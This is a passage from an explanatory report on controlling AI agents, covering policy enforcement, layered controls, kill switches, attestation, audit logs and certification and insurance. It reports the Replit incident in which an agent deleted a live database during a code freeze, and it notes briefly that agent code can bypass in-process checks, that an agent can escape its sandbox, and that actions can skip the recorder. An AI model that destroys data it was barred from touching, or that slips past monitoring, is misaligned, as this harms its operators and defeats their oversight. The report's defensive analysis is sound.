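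Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is an open-source package that checks agents' actions against policy. If a developer runs these checks inside the agent's own program, generated code can also bypass them unless another barrier prevents it. OpenShell provides such a barrier, so the two can complement each other.

### Policies that depend on earlier steps

A platform that checks each request separately can miss harm that builds up over several requests. Suppose the retailer lets its agent issue refunds of up to $100, and the agent refunds the same customer $60 three times for one lamp. Each refund is within the limit, but together they come to $180.

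Kaptein and colleagues propose a general form for policies that could catch this. They treat each policy as a function:

$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \rightarrow [0,1]$$

Here $\pi_j$ is one policy, and its result is the probability that the next action would violate it. The function has four inputs:

- $A$ is the agent's identity, along with registered details such as its purpose and owner.
- $P_i$ is the path so far, meaning the steps the agent has already taken and their results.
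- $s^*$ is the action the agent proposes to take next.
- $\Sigma$ is the state of the organisation, including relevant facts about what other agents have done.

Ordinary access control uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. It returns 0 if the action is allowed and 1 if it isn't. A policy against repeated refunds also needs the path, because it has to add the new payment to the earlier ones. If three different agents each paid $60, no single agent's path would reveal the problem, so the policy would need the organisation's shared state. Prompts don't fit the formula because they influence which actions the model proposes but don't evaluate them.

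The function must always return the same result for the same inputs, so that an auditor can later reproduce a decision. It doesn't have to reread the whole history each time; for the refund policy, the engine only has to keep a running total for each order.

To combine several policies, Kaptein and colleagues calculate the probability that an action violates at least one of them:

$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j (1-\pi_j)$$

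The engine then allows the action, pauses it (perhaps to ask a person), or blocks it. The organisation sets the thresholds, aiming to get as much useful work done as possible while keeping expected violations within a set limit.

If ten policies each return 5%, the formula gives a combined score of about 40%, which might be enough to block an action that no single policy would have blocked. Kaptein and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend trying new policies in a mode that only records what they would have done. The formula also assumes that the violations are independent. If all ten policies are triggered by the same outside email address, the true probability could be as low as 5%.

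A bigger difficulty is that nobody yet has the data to turn these scores into real probabilities. Of the actions that score 0.7, 70% should be violations. Checking that requires a large collection of agent sessions in which people have marked the violations. Kyvvu's engine currently treats its scores as measures of severity. The paper reports no experiments, so it is mainly useful for showing what information each kind of rule requires.

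By that standard, the checks NVIDIA describes for OpenShell mostly concern the current request. They go further than basic access control because they can examine what the agent is requesting, but they wouldn't by themselves add up three refunds. The retailer's payment system could do that more simply by enforcing a limit per order.

### Which rules suit run-time enforcement

Some rules are poor candidates for automatic checks however much information the platform has. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, offers a rubric for finding the good ones. A rule suits run-time enforcement if:

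- the harm has to be prevented before the action, because finding it later would be too late;
- the software can observe the relevant facts in advance;
- someone can write the rule precisely;
- applying the rule takes little social or ethical judgement;
- a mistake would be hard to reverse;
- the system can record clearly what the control did.

Koch applies the rubric to an agent that buys supplies for a company. A rule that only approved vendors may receive orders scores high, because the software can compare the vendor's number with a list before placing the order. A rule that a person must approve purchases above €5,000 also scores high. A requirement to rank suppliers fairly scores low, because fairness is too open-ended for an automatic check before each action. Koch assigns that requirement to careful design, regular audits and human review.

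The same reasoning sorts the retailer's rules:

| Rule | What the check would need to know | Can the platform enforce it at run time? |
|---|---|---|
| Contact only the support service | Where the request is going | Yes |
| Get a person's approval for refunds above $100 | The amount and whether someone approved it | Yes |
| Refund only goods that arrived damaged | Whether the lamp was really broken | Partly; it can require a photo or delivery record |
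| Treat similar complaints alike | How the agent handled many other cases | No; an audit can look for patterns |

The third rule shows how a policy can fail to serve its purpose. The retailer wants to know whether the lamp was broken, but the software can only check whether the customer supplied a photo. A customer could send a picture of someone else's lamp, or might have a broken lamp but no picture of it.

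Koch also recommends recording, for each control, who is acting, what they want to do, what it affects, the conditions, the decision, the evidence to keep and the person responsible. This is sensible because it exposes rules that nobody is responsible for or that can't be checked with the available data. Koch doesn't test whether companies that use the method have fewer failures. Koch also notes that run-time checks work best when the agent starts with few tools and narrow credentials, which applies to OpenShell as well.

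### When a permitted action is wrong

Even a precise, fully enforced rule can allow a harmful action. In the Replit case, the agent deleted a live database that was reportedly also used for development. A policy that let the agent change only the development database would have looked reasonable, but a platform enforcing it would have allowed the deletion, because the development database was also the live one. A policy prover would also have missed the problem unless its model included that fact.

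A policy enforcing the code freeze would have stopped the deletion, but someone would have had to write it and switch it on and off with the freeze. Permanently blocking all deletions would make the agent much less useful, since deleting test data is a normal part of developing software.

The retailer faces the same problem with refunds. An agent allowed to refund up to $100 might refund $60 to a customer who falsely claims that a lamp arrived damaged. The request comes from the right agent, goes to the right service and stays under the limit, and nothing in it shows that the claim is false.

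Operators can reduce this problem by limiting the damage an agent can do within its permissions. Having the agent work in a separate development database protects live data from mistaken deletions. A limit of $500 a day on the agent's refunds would cap the retailer's daily loss from mistaken refunds, even if no control could identify them. However, someone still has to foresee the danger to set these limits.

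### How much does a second layer add?

Vendors often recommend several layers of control so that one will catch what another misses. This helps less if the layers make the same mistakes.

Suppose that one layer misses 5% of harmful actions and a second misses 20%. Out of 1,000 harmful actions, the first layer lets 50 through. If the second layer misses 20% of those 50, then 10 actions get past both, or 1% of the total. This is the result of multiplying the two rates:

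$$0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.01$$

The multiplication is valid only if the misses are independent, meaning that the actions the first layer misses are no harder than average for the second to catch. In general, the second number should be the rate at which the second layer misses actions that the first has missed. If that rate is 60%, 30 of the 1,000 actions get through, or 3%.

In the worst case, both layers use the same mistaken policy and the second layer misses all 50. The combined miss rate is then 5%, the same as the first layer's alone. The second layer's overall miss rate can still be 20%, because the 50 actions could all be among the 200 it misses. If the second layer instead catches all 50, the combined rate is zero. The separate rates of 5% and 20% therefore show only that the combined rate is between 0% and 5%.

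OpenShell and Sentry could share mistakes in this way. NVIDIA reports that ServiceNow's AI Passport, which manages agents' authority, carries the same policies to both. This lets a company withdraw an agent's access everywhere within seconds, but it also means that an error in a policy can reach both layers. Because Sentry runs on a separate processor, it may still be able to stop an agent that gets out of its sandbox through a software flaw, but it will also enforce a refund limit that someone has typed incorrectly. Sentry's optional models for spotting unusual behaviour might catch some of these policy errors, but only if the resulting behaviour looks unusual.

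A buyer can measure the benefit by running the second layer on harmful actions that the first has missed. The test should also count false blocks, which tend to increase as layers are added. If one layer blocks 2% of legitimate actions and the other blocks 3%, together they block between 3% and 5%, depending on how many of the same actions both block. An extra layer could therefore stop more of the retailer's legitimate replies without preventing any more harm.

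## What can agent identities and signed records prove?

Some harmful actions will get past every layer of control, and someone will have to investigate them. Suppose the retailer's agent refunds $90 for a lamp, and the carrier later says the lamp arrived intact. An investigator would ask which agent made the payment, on whose behalf, with what permission and running what software. With the right identities and records, the retailer could answer all four questions and still not know whether the agent should have paid.

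### Which agent acted, and for whom

Shared credentials make it hard to tell agents apart. If three support agents use the same payment key, the payment system's log shows only that somebody used the key. The usual remedy is to give each agent its own credential and register it under a named owner. A signed request then shows that the sender held that agent's key, but the sender could be someone who stole it.

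The customer asked for the refund, but the agent's authority to pay it came from the retailer, perhaps from its head of support. If the record named only the customer, it would not show the investigator who at the retailer had approved the arrangement. Shikiar, FIDO's chief executive, argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that every action should trace back to a real person who can withdraw the agent's authority at any time.

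That authority should also have limits. The retailer could issue a token that covers refunds of up to $100 on one ticket and expires after ten minutes. Okta's *Give every AI agent an identity* describes a product that issues short-lived tokens, sends tool calls through a gateway that checks whether a user has delegated the task, and schedules reviews to remove permissions that an agent no longer needs.

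Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, a guide to what its Agent Governance Toolkit leaves out, describes what can happen without such limits. An agent receives an email token for one task and keeps it during an unrelated one. Anyone who compromises the agent during the second task can also send email. The toolkit doesn't track which credentials an agent holds or cancel them between tasks, so Microsoft suggests short-lived credentials from a separate secrets manager.

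### Cutting off an agent's access

If the retailer suspects its agent, it will want to withdraw the agent's access at once. Okta advertises "an instant kill switch" that contains the agent across every system. But as of June 2026, according to Okta's support page, an administrator had to manually disable the agent's record, the linked application and the server that authorises its tokens. Odd behaviour by the agent did not trigger the switch, although Okta planned to add automatic triggers.

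Those three steps stop the agent from getting new tokens, but tokens it already has stay valid until they expire or an administrator revokes them. Suppose the agent receives a one-hour token at 10:00 and an administrator disables the agent at 10:05. Unless the administrator also revokes the token, the agent can keep issuing refunds until 11:00. Even then, a payment system that checks only a token's signature and expiry time, without checking with Okta that the token is still valid, would keep accepting the revoked token until it expires.

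Okta's existing link with ServiceNow also blocks only new tokens. The Paypers reports that the two companies want a kill switch that works across platforms, and that they hope to advance the open standards it would need. Companies would have to share at least four things for such a switch to work:

- a name for the agent that every system recognises, so that the payment company knows which caller to refuse;
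- a common format for the revocation message, with a way to check that the sender has the right to revoke that agent;
- a way to find the tokens the agent already holds, including any it has passed to other agents;
- a deadline for acting on the message and a way to confirm that each system has done so.

Checking the sender matters because an attacker who could forge these messages could shut down a company's legitimate agents. The Non-Human & AI Identity Journal notes that no universal standard for instant shutdown exists yet, and that when each service manages its own tokens, access must be revoked separately at each one. One slow supplier can therefore leave an agent partly active. Babu's *Your agent does not log in. SCIM does not know that*, a post for the identity vendor SecureAuth, similarly notes that closing a departing employee's account may not cancel the tokens that the employee's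 agents have stored.

### How FIDO would prove what a user approved

When a customer sends her own agent to shop, the retailer needs evidence that she agreed to the purchase. The designs that Google and Mastercard contributed to FIDO are called the Agent Payments Protocol and Verifiable Intent, according to the FIDO Alliance (2026). Nishant Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, explains that the Google protocol records consent in "mandates", which are signed digital documents that state what the user allows. The final specifications may differ, but a purchase under the current designs might go like this:

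1. The customer wants to replace her lamp. She approves a checkout mandate for a desk lamp from this retailer and a payment mandate for up to $80 on a particular card. Both are "open", because nobody has chosen a lamp yet.
2. Her agent finds a lamp for $65. The mandates become "closed", which ties them to that order and that amount.
3. The retailer and the card issuer check the signatures and confirm that the order is within her limits.

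Verifiable Intent supplies the evidence for the last step. It links the customer to a cryptographic key, often through the security features of her phone or computer, and records her limits in a form that other companies can check. This should help in a dispute over an $85 lamp, because the bank could see that she had approved only $80.

It would help less if she wanted a white lamp, didn't mention the colour and received a black one. When she isn't present at checkout, her agent can authorise the closed mandate. The evidence then shows that she approved the limits and that the purchase fell within them, but not that she approved this lamp.

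### How attestation shows what software ran

A credential identifies the agent, but the software behind it may have changed since the retailer issued the credential. Attestation can help detect such changes. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the research organisation MITRE and two companies, describes how attestation works on processors that can isolate a program's memory from the rest of the machine. The processor produces a report containing hashes of the software at launch, which are short fingerprints that change if even one byte of the software changes. It signs the report with a key built into the chip. A separate program, the appraiser, compares the hashes with those the approved software should produce. The company relying on the result can then decide, for example, whether to release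 a password to the agent.

Most current systems check software only at launch. Spina and colleagues point out that software can pass the check and then load unauthorised code an hour later. They propose repeating the checks while the program runs and extending them to the operating system's kernel and the program's behaviour. The draft sets out an architecture but doesn't measure how many attacks the extra checks would catch.

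TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) applies attestation to agents. According to the Linux Foundation (2026), OPAQUE, which sells software for protected computing, developed TRACE with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute, then contributed it to the foundation in August 2026. The foundation first announced that the Coalition for Secure AI would host the technical work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) reports that the foundation and OPAQUE later removed every mention of the coalition, so it is unclear who will host the work.

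The documentation for TRACE (2026) includes a sample record for a payments agent on an AMD processor. The record contains the agent's name, the model and its version, a measurement of the running software, a hash of the policy, and a hash of the agent's tool calls with a count of three. The AMD chip attests to the measurement of the software. Most of the other entries come from software running inside the protected environment, so they are only as reliable as that software. The sample also includes a hash of the model's weights, but the model is Anthropic's Claude, and a retailer that calls Claude over the internet can't measure the weights itself. It would need evidence of the weights from whoever runs the model.

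The record names the verifier that compared the measurements with the approved values, along with its verdict. Anyone who receives the record can check the signatures without contacting whoever issued it. They still have to trust the chip maker's keys and the verifier's judgement. TRACE combines several existing standards:

| Standard | What it contributes to TRACE |
|---|---|
| RATS | Defines who produces evidence, who checks it and who relies on it |
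| EAT | The signed envelope that holds the record |
| SPIFFE | A name for the running agent |
| SLSA | Evidence of how and where somebody built the software |
| EAR | A format for the verifier's verdict |
| SCITT | A log that allows additions but no quiet changes |
| MCP and A2A | The tool calls and messages between agents that the record covers |
| AIBOM | A list of the model's components |

TRACE has limits, which are described in its own documentation. *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that TRACE doesn't record the model's reasoning or protect the hardware from side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing or power use. The specification was still a developer preview when it launched in June.

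OPAQUE's Agent Manifest is an open standard that lets outsiders verify an agent's identity and governance. It builds on Microsoft's toolkit, according to Enterprise AI World's *OPAQUE Unveils OPAQUE 3.0, Delivering an Agent Governance Toolkit with Verifiable Identity*. OPAQUE released it with Confidential MCP, which enforces policy on tool calls inside protected hardware and issues a signed receipt for each action. TRACE standardises the evidence, while Agent Manifest and Confidential MCP also cover the agent and the enforcement. The projects overlap heavily, and TRACE uses a Confidential MCP runtime as its reference implementation.

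Microsoft's guide shows how such a receipt could be genuine but misleading. If a developer forgets to load any policy files, the toolkit allows every action by default, yet its dashboard can show the agent as "governed". Unless OPAQUE has changed this default, hardware could correctly attest that the agent ran under a policy with no rules.

### Why authorised does not mean appropriate

The evidence described so far supports some claims about the $90 refund much better than others:

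| Claim | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|
| "This software ran here" | Yes, for the moment of measurement. Later changes require repeated checks. |
| "This record was not altered" | Yes, from the moment of signing. The record could still have been incomplete or wrong when the software wrote it. |
| "This action was authorised" | Yes, if the evidence links the action to a valid delegation and to the policy in force at the time. |
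| "This action was appropriate" | No. This depends on facts and judgements outside the record. |

The last claim doesn't follow because a refund can satisfy every rule even if the customer's story is false, and the record may not show that. If one customer's lamp really was broken and another customer sent a borrowed picture of a broken lamp, the records of their two $90 refunds could match on everything the platform checks. To tell them apart, the investigator would have to inspect the lamps or find other evidence about the deliveries.

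In *Identity is not enough*, a presentation at an ITU workshop in Geneva, Gorlla (2026) argued that an agent can be "verified, authorized, and still wrong". His example was an insurer whose AI system had a valid identity and authorisation but produced a false positive with more than $1 million at stake. The insurer is unnamed, and Gorlla's company, CTGT, was arguing for the kind of check that it says caught the error.

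Gorlla proposes a third layer of trust, which he calls behavioural conformance. Software would check each output against a named set of policies, decide whether to allow it, correct it, block it or send it to a person, and sign a record of the decision. This could catch errors that identity and permission checks miss. But for the $90 refund, the signed record would show only what the retailer already knew, that the refund passed its rules.

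### When a log is good enough

Even the question of authorisation requires a record with the right contents. Solozobov (2026), in *DEMM-Bench*, examines how often a checker would accept inadequate records merely because records exist. Solozobov, an independent researcher, asks eight things about a single decision:

- who performed the action;
- on whose authority they acted;
- what the agent requested and what actually happened;
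- which policy applied;
- what information or reasoning supported the decision;
- which data, tools or accounts the action touched;
- which versions of the model, instructions and tools were in use;
- how strong the proof is for each answer.

The benchmark contains 64 synthetic cases covering eight kinds of record, such as delegation tokens and tool-call logs. Each kind appears once in complete form and seven times with something missing or contradictory. For example, one damaged version lacks the evidence of who delegated the task, and another lacks the policy. Fixed rules determine the correct answers. A case passes only if the investigator can establish everything they need from the records, so the eight complete cases pass and the other 56 fail.

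Solozobov then applied six ways of judging the records:

| The checker accepts a case if... | Cases accepted | Accepted wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| it contains any trace of the decision | 56 | 48 |
| the records have a valid format | 56 | 48 |
| it contains a signed or tamper-evident entry | 40 | 32 |
| it contains all four items on a checklist of standard documents | 8 | 0 |
| the records pass a validator made for that kind of record | 8 | 0 |
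| Solozobov's scorer finds every required property | 8 | 0 |

Solozobov calls a wrong acceptance an "overclaim" and divides by all 64 cases, which gives rates of 75%, 75% and 50% for the first three methods. Of the 56 inadequate cases, a checker that looked for any trace accepted 86%, and one that looked for a signed entry accepted 57%. All three methods accepted every case with missing delegation or policy evidence, where an investigator couldn't establish who the agent was acting for or with what permission.

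These rates are a poor guide to how often real logs fall short, because Solozobov chose how many cases to damage and how. The last three rows also complicate the argument for a detailed scorer, because the checklist and the validators judged every case correctly. On these cases, the scorer had no advantage in deciding whether the records were sufficient. It also tries to identify what is missing, but it classified only 56% of the individual properties correctly. It did worst on what the agent requested and what happened, at 25%. The results are good evidence that checking only whether a log exists is a poor test, but they don't yet support a particular replacement.

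The eight questions are a useful way to read TRACE's sample record, although Solozobov did not test TRACE. An investigator could learn the agent's name, the model version and which policy applied. The sample has no field for the person on whose authority the agent acted. It also has only a hash of the tool calls, so an investigator would need the original transcript to learn what the agent requested.

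Even the transcript might not show whether an action succeeded. Microsoft warns in its guide that its toolkit's audit log records what an agent attempted and whether the policy allowed it, but doesn't confirm the result. The log could show a $90 refund as allowed even if the bank later rejected it.

A log can also omit actions. Siddhant Khare, who develops a tool for recording agents' sessions, points out that a recorder can't capture an event it never receives. If the agent reached the payment system by a route that bypassed the recorder, the log would be intact but lack the refund. A draft that an individual submitted to the IETF, the internet's main standards body, therefore calls for records whose omissions outsiders can detect. The retailer could detect some omissions by comparing the agent's log with the payment company's list of refunds.

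### The privacy cost of keeping everything

Companies that try to answer Solozobov's questions have a reason to keep more data. To answer all of them for one refund, the retailer might have to store the customer's complaint, her address, her receipt and everything the agent read while deciding. Across thousands of tickets, the log would become a second copy of the customer database, and more people could probably read it. The log might also contain passwords that passed through the agent's tools.

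Vendors mainly respond by sharing proof of the data without the data itself. TRACE puts a hash of the tool calls in its record. Veridic's *Evidence Envelope Specification* (2026) does the same for a model's reasoning and adds receipts that mark removed fields. FIDO's approach would show the retailer and the bank different parts of a customer's mandate. Spina and colleagues would keep the raw measurements inside the protected environment and publish only the signed verdict.

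These methods reduce how many people see the data, but somebody still has to keep the original. If the retailer deletes the transcript, an investigator can't use the hash to learn what the agent did, only to confirm that a transcript produced later is the same one. A plain hash can also reveal information that is easy to guess. Someone who suspects a hashed field contains a refund amount could hash every amount from $0.01 to $100 and look for a match, unless the software mixed in a secret random value before hashing.

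The retailer therefore still has to decide how long to keep the transcripts and who may open them. It could hold them encrypted for as long as customers can dispute a refund, and require two people to approve access. Deleting them sooner would better protect customers from a leak, but a customer who complained after the deletion would have no way to show what the agent had read.

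## What does a certificate, an audit or an insurance policy for agents assure?

The retailer can keep its own logs, but it can't see inside the company that sold it the agent, so it has to rely on checks by others. A buyer like this may get any of four things: the supplier's own statement, a qualification from a platform that lists the product, an independent audit against a standard, or an insurer's willingness to pay for losses. An audit can be good evidence that a supplier has certain controls and that they worked when someone tested them. Insurance moves part of the cost of a failure to the insurer. None of the four measures how much harm the controls prevent.

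| What the buyer sees | Who checks | What they examine | How often | Who pays for the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's statement | The supplier | Whatever it chooses | When it chooses | The supplier |
| Partner qualification, such as ServiceNow's | The platform's owner | Whether the product meets the owner's requirements and works with the platform | Before listing | Not known; ServiceNow also sells some of the products |
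| Independent audit | An outside auditor | Controls, against a published standard | Usually every year | The supplier |
| Insurance policy | The insurer | How likely claims are and what they would cost | Usually at each renewal | The policyholder, through the premium |

A supplier's statement provides some assurance, because a false one can lead to a lawsuit. But the supplier decides what to test and can leave out bad results.

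ServiceNow certifies products for its governance alliance and also tests their integration before listing them, The Paypers reports. These tests can show, for example, whether an order to cut off an agent reaches one company's software from another's. But the announced terms include no pass marks or failure rates, so a listing is better evidence that products work together than that they make agents safer.

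### Suitably designed or operating effectively

The most familiar audit in business software is SOC 2, a type of report defined by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). An accounting firm examines a supplier's controls over security and, if the supplier chooses, over other matters such as availability and confidentiality. A Type I report covers the design of the controls at one point in time, as the insurance software maker Percipience (2026) explained when it received one. A Type II report also covers whether the controls operated effectively over a period, often six to twelve months.

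Suppose the retailer requires a manager to approve every refund above $100. For a Type I report, the auditor might visit on 1 March, read the rule and check that the payment system is set to send those refunds to a manager. If someone switched the setting off on 2 March, the report would still be accurate for 1 March. For a Type II report covering January to June, the auditor might pick 40 refunds above $100 and check that a manager approved each one before the money moved. If two had no approval, the report would list them as exceptions.

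Type II is much stronger evidence, but "operating effectively" means only that the approvals happened. The manager may have approved all 40 refunds without reading the complaints, and some of the customers may have been lying. The auditor also has nothing to compare the results with. If the retailer paid 12 wrongful refunds in those six months, the auditor can't tell whether it would have paid 12 or 100 without the rule.

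*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a proposed framework for evaluating companies' agents, would test the control directly, for example by checking whether a $75,000 payment stays unsent until it has the required approval. This would be better evidence that the control works, but it wouldn't measure how often the company needed it.

### Auditing the organisation: ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to govern its use of AI. An outside certification body checks that the organisation has such a system and follows it. Certificates usually last three years, with shorter audits in between. Companies that build or use AI can seek certification, so the retailer could apply.

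To pass, the retailer might name someone responsible for the support agent, record wrongful refunds as a risk and review that risk every year. These sensible steps make the retailer more likely to notice a problem, but it could take all of them while its agent paid one false claim in twenty. The standard targets the management system rather than the agent's behaviour, as cybersecurity executive Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Zeltser also notes that SOC 2 doesn't cover risks specific to agents.

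### Auditing the agent: AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025 to try to fill that gap. TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1* reports that the company's founders are Rune Kvist, one of Anthropic's first employees, and Rajiv Dattani, former chief operating officer of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The standard has more than 50 controls in six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. AIUC updates it every quarter, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits against it, so a buyer should ask which release a certificate refers to.

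AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, uses an unauthorised refund as an example. Under the release of 15 July, an auditor could look for:

- settings that restrict which tools the agent can call and check its requests (control D003.1);
- limits on the number or value of transactions (D003.2);
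- records of the agent's tool calls (D003.3);
- a person's approval for sensitive actions, as an optional extra (D003.4);
- the results of an independent test that tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions or reach restricted data (D004.1).

This is close to what the retailer needs to know, and far more specific about the agent than a SOC 2 report would normally be. AIUC adds that the company using the agent, not the assessor, must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

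An outside auditor examines evidence such as production code, settings and logs. AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews the auditor's findings and issues the certificate. AIUC repeats its tests every quarter, but Zeltser warns that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer should also ask for the latest quarterly results. He also advises buyers to look closely at the safety and society controls, because a supplier can satisfy some of them with documents alone.

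The tests put the agent in situations modelled on real failures, including attempts at prompt injection. TecnoAndroid reports that AI helps to run and analyse the tests and that people make the final check. The number of tests varies a lot. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) reports more than 5,000 simulations for ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents. KPMG (2026) reported more than 900 tests of aIQ Capture, an agent platform it developed. KPMG also names the customer-service agent Fin, the legal AI company Harvey, and the coding tools Cursor and Lovable as certificate holders. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, also holds a certificate, as well as ISO 42001 certification and a SOC 2 Type II report.

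Published results are thin. CFO Dive reported that KPMG's tests identified no critical or major vulnerabilities, which leaves open how many minor failures there were and what counted as major. Even a perfect score would prove less than the number of tests suggests. Suppose an agent passed all 900 tests, and that the tests were a random sample of its real work. The highest failure rate $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with that result, at the usual 95% level of confidence, solves

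$$(1-p)^{900} = 0.05$$

which gives a rate of about 0.33%. For a retailer with 100,000 tickets a year, that would allow up to about 330 failures. The real tests are not a random sample. They are deliberately difficult, which could make the true rate lower, but they can also miss situations that are common in one retailer's business.

### What the certificate leaves to the buyer

Schellman, an auditing firm, describes AIUC-1 as evaluating "specific agent deployments". That description is hard to apply to a supplier like ElevenLabs, whose platform powers over three million voice agents for other companies. Each customer can give its agents different instructions, tools and data, so a test of the supplier's own setup can't cover them all.

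AIUC acknowledges in its submission that certificates held by a supplier "do not by themselves demonstrate" that a particular use of AI has the right settings and controls. A supplier's certificate would remain valid even if the retailer mistyped its refund limit, so someone would still have to check the retailer's settings.

Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier also decides which agent, tools and data the certificate covers. He recommends that buyers find out exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the auditor examined. Otherwise, a retailer might discover that the audited agent could only answer questions and that the supplier added the refund tool after the audit.

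Some of the marketing ignores these limits and overstates what the certificate means. In Fieldguide's announcement, Dattani said that auditors can now "confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy". Two months later, AIUC's submission, to which Dattani contributed, recommended that neither certification nor assurance imply a guarantee of safety.

### Who checks the auditors?

For SOC 2, the AICPA sets the rules and accounting firms review one another's work. CertPro, a compliance company, reported that the AICPA planned to expand its oversight of these peer reviews from 1 June 2026. The AICPA has also proposed changes to the criteria auditors apply in SOC 2, according to the Journal of Accountancy. For ISO 42001, separate accreditation bodies decide which firms are competent to certify. One of them, ANAB in the United States, accredited its first certifier for the standard in September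 2024.

AIUC accredits the auditors for its own standard. Schellman (2026) became the first accredited auditor in February. Sensiba (2026) received full accreditation in November, after AIUC watched it audit Cresta, a customer-service AI company. Watching an audit is a reasonable test of competence, but AIUC needs auditors to expand its business, so it is less independent than an outside accreditor would be.

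The AICPA's involvement could make certification more independent. In October it announced a partnership with AIUC on a certification that the two call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). How much this helps will depend on whether the AICPA can discipline a careless auditor or change a weak test.

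California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors, which would make it easier to find out who an auditor is but would not show that a particular audit was thorough. Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, to undergo audits from 2028. It does not cover a retailer that only deploys an agent, and even a rigorous audit of the model's developer would not examine the retailer's refund limit or credentials.

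### The arguments over certification

The best argument for certification is that it lets buyers compare suppliers' claims. Without a shared standard, the retailer would have to weigh one supplier's "enterprise-grade security" against another's "responsible AI", or design its own tests. Resilient Cyber, whose author belongs to the consortium of security leaders that advises on AIUC-1, argues that organisations without standards have to improvise, usually poorly. A small retailer can't afford thousands of tests of every agent it considers, but a supplier can pay for them once and show the results to many buyers. Suppliers can also advertise the certificate in the public registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

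Certification can also put pressure on weak suppliers. If large customers refuse to buy an uncertified agent, its maker has to add the missing controls or lose sales. This could reduce harm even if buyers never read the reports, provided the required controls are the right ones.

The most serious objection is that the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, and auditors want repeat business. Zeltser writes that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have already threatened the credibility of SOC 2. He compares AIUC-1 to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated. AIUC has a greater conflict of interest than an ordinary auditor because it writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to companies that pass.

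One reply from AIUC's defenders, made in the podcast episode *AIUC-1* with Dattani and an auditor from Schellman, is that a lenient auditor can't simply approve suppliers, because they must pass thousands of adversarial tests. This is partly right, since AIUC runs those tests itself. But AIUC also chooses the scenarios, and it has a commercial interest in seeing more suppliers certified.

The other reply is that insurance discourages lenient certification, because AIUC would lose money if certified agents caused expensive failures. The strength of this incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. The podcast links the insurance to Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers share risks, and AIUC's announcement about ElevenLabs says "leading insurers" offer the policy. If those insurers pay most of the claims while AIUC collects certificate fees, AIUC has much less incentive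 to fail a weak supplier. A buyer should ask what share of the losses AIUC carries.

Certificates also go out of date, since a supplier might pass in January and replace the model in February. AIUC's submission lists changes after which a company should reassess an agent, including a new model version, different instructions, additional tools or broader permissions. Many suppliers make such changes more often than once a quarter. Retesting only the affected parts would be cheaper than a full audit, but somebody has to decide which parts those are, and a small edit to a language model's instructions can alter its behaviour in unexpected places.

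Certification might also attract weaker firms, because a supplier that buyers distrust has more to gain from a certificate than a well-known one that can sell on its reputation. If passing is easy, certified firms could end up worse than average. There is no sign of this yet, since the named holders of AIUC-1 certificates include established companies, but nobody is known to have published incident rates for certified and uncertified agents. AIUC itself points out another risk if certification is widely adopted: many companies could rely on the same few assessors and test methods, and all be falsely confident about the same weakness.

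### What an insurer's money shows

Insurers have more reason than most to care whether a control works, because they pay when it fails. In February 2026 ElevenLabs became the first company to go live with a policy backed by AIUC-1. The policy covers the actions of voice agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy, such as giving someone incorrect information. AIUC says the certification tests give insurers the "empirical risk profile" they need. The tests can help, but an insurer also needs to know how often agents fail in ordinary use and what each failure costs.

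Fini's *AIUC-1*, a glossary entry from a company that sells customer-support AI, overstates what the insurance provides by calling it a "financial guarantee" of an agent's conformance. An insurer can profit from covering risky agents if it charges enough. Suppose 1,000 retailers each have a 5% chance of losing $200,000 in a year. Expected claims are $10 million, or $10,000 per retailer. At a premium of $15,000 each, the insurer would expect to have $5 million left for its costs and profit, even though about 50 retailers would suffer a serious loss. Its willingness to insure them shows that it thinks the premium covers the risk, but not that the risk is low.

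An insurance policy's price, exclusions and maximum payout are more informative than its existence. If an insurer charged half as much for agents with a certain control, that would suggest it expected the control to reduce claims, though the discount could also be a way to win customers in a new market. The evidence would be stronger if the insurer based the discount on past losses.

Many companies may not know whether their insurance covers AI. In *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (2026), Rosanes reports that insurers are split over covering AI and have no clear standard. Policies that don't mention AI could lead to disputes over cyber claims, professional errors and harm to third parties. Some insurers are adding explicit wording. In *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy* (2026), Recamara reports that CFC extended its AI cover to its intellectual-property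 policy in September. This could help if an agent copied someone's work, but it would be of little use to a retailer whose agent had paid false refund claims.

Insurance claims could eventually provide the data on losses that audits lack. An insurer knows how many companies it covers, what controls they declared and how much it paid in claims. With enough policies, it could compare losses among similar retailers with and without a particular control, and researchers could use those losses as an outcome in a field study. The data would still leave out near misses, losses too small to claim for and harm to customers that nobody had to compensate.

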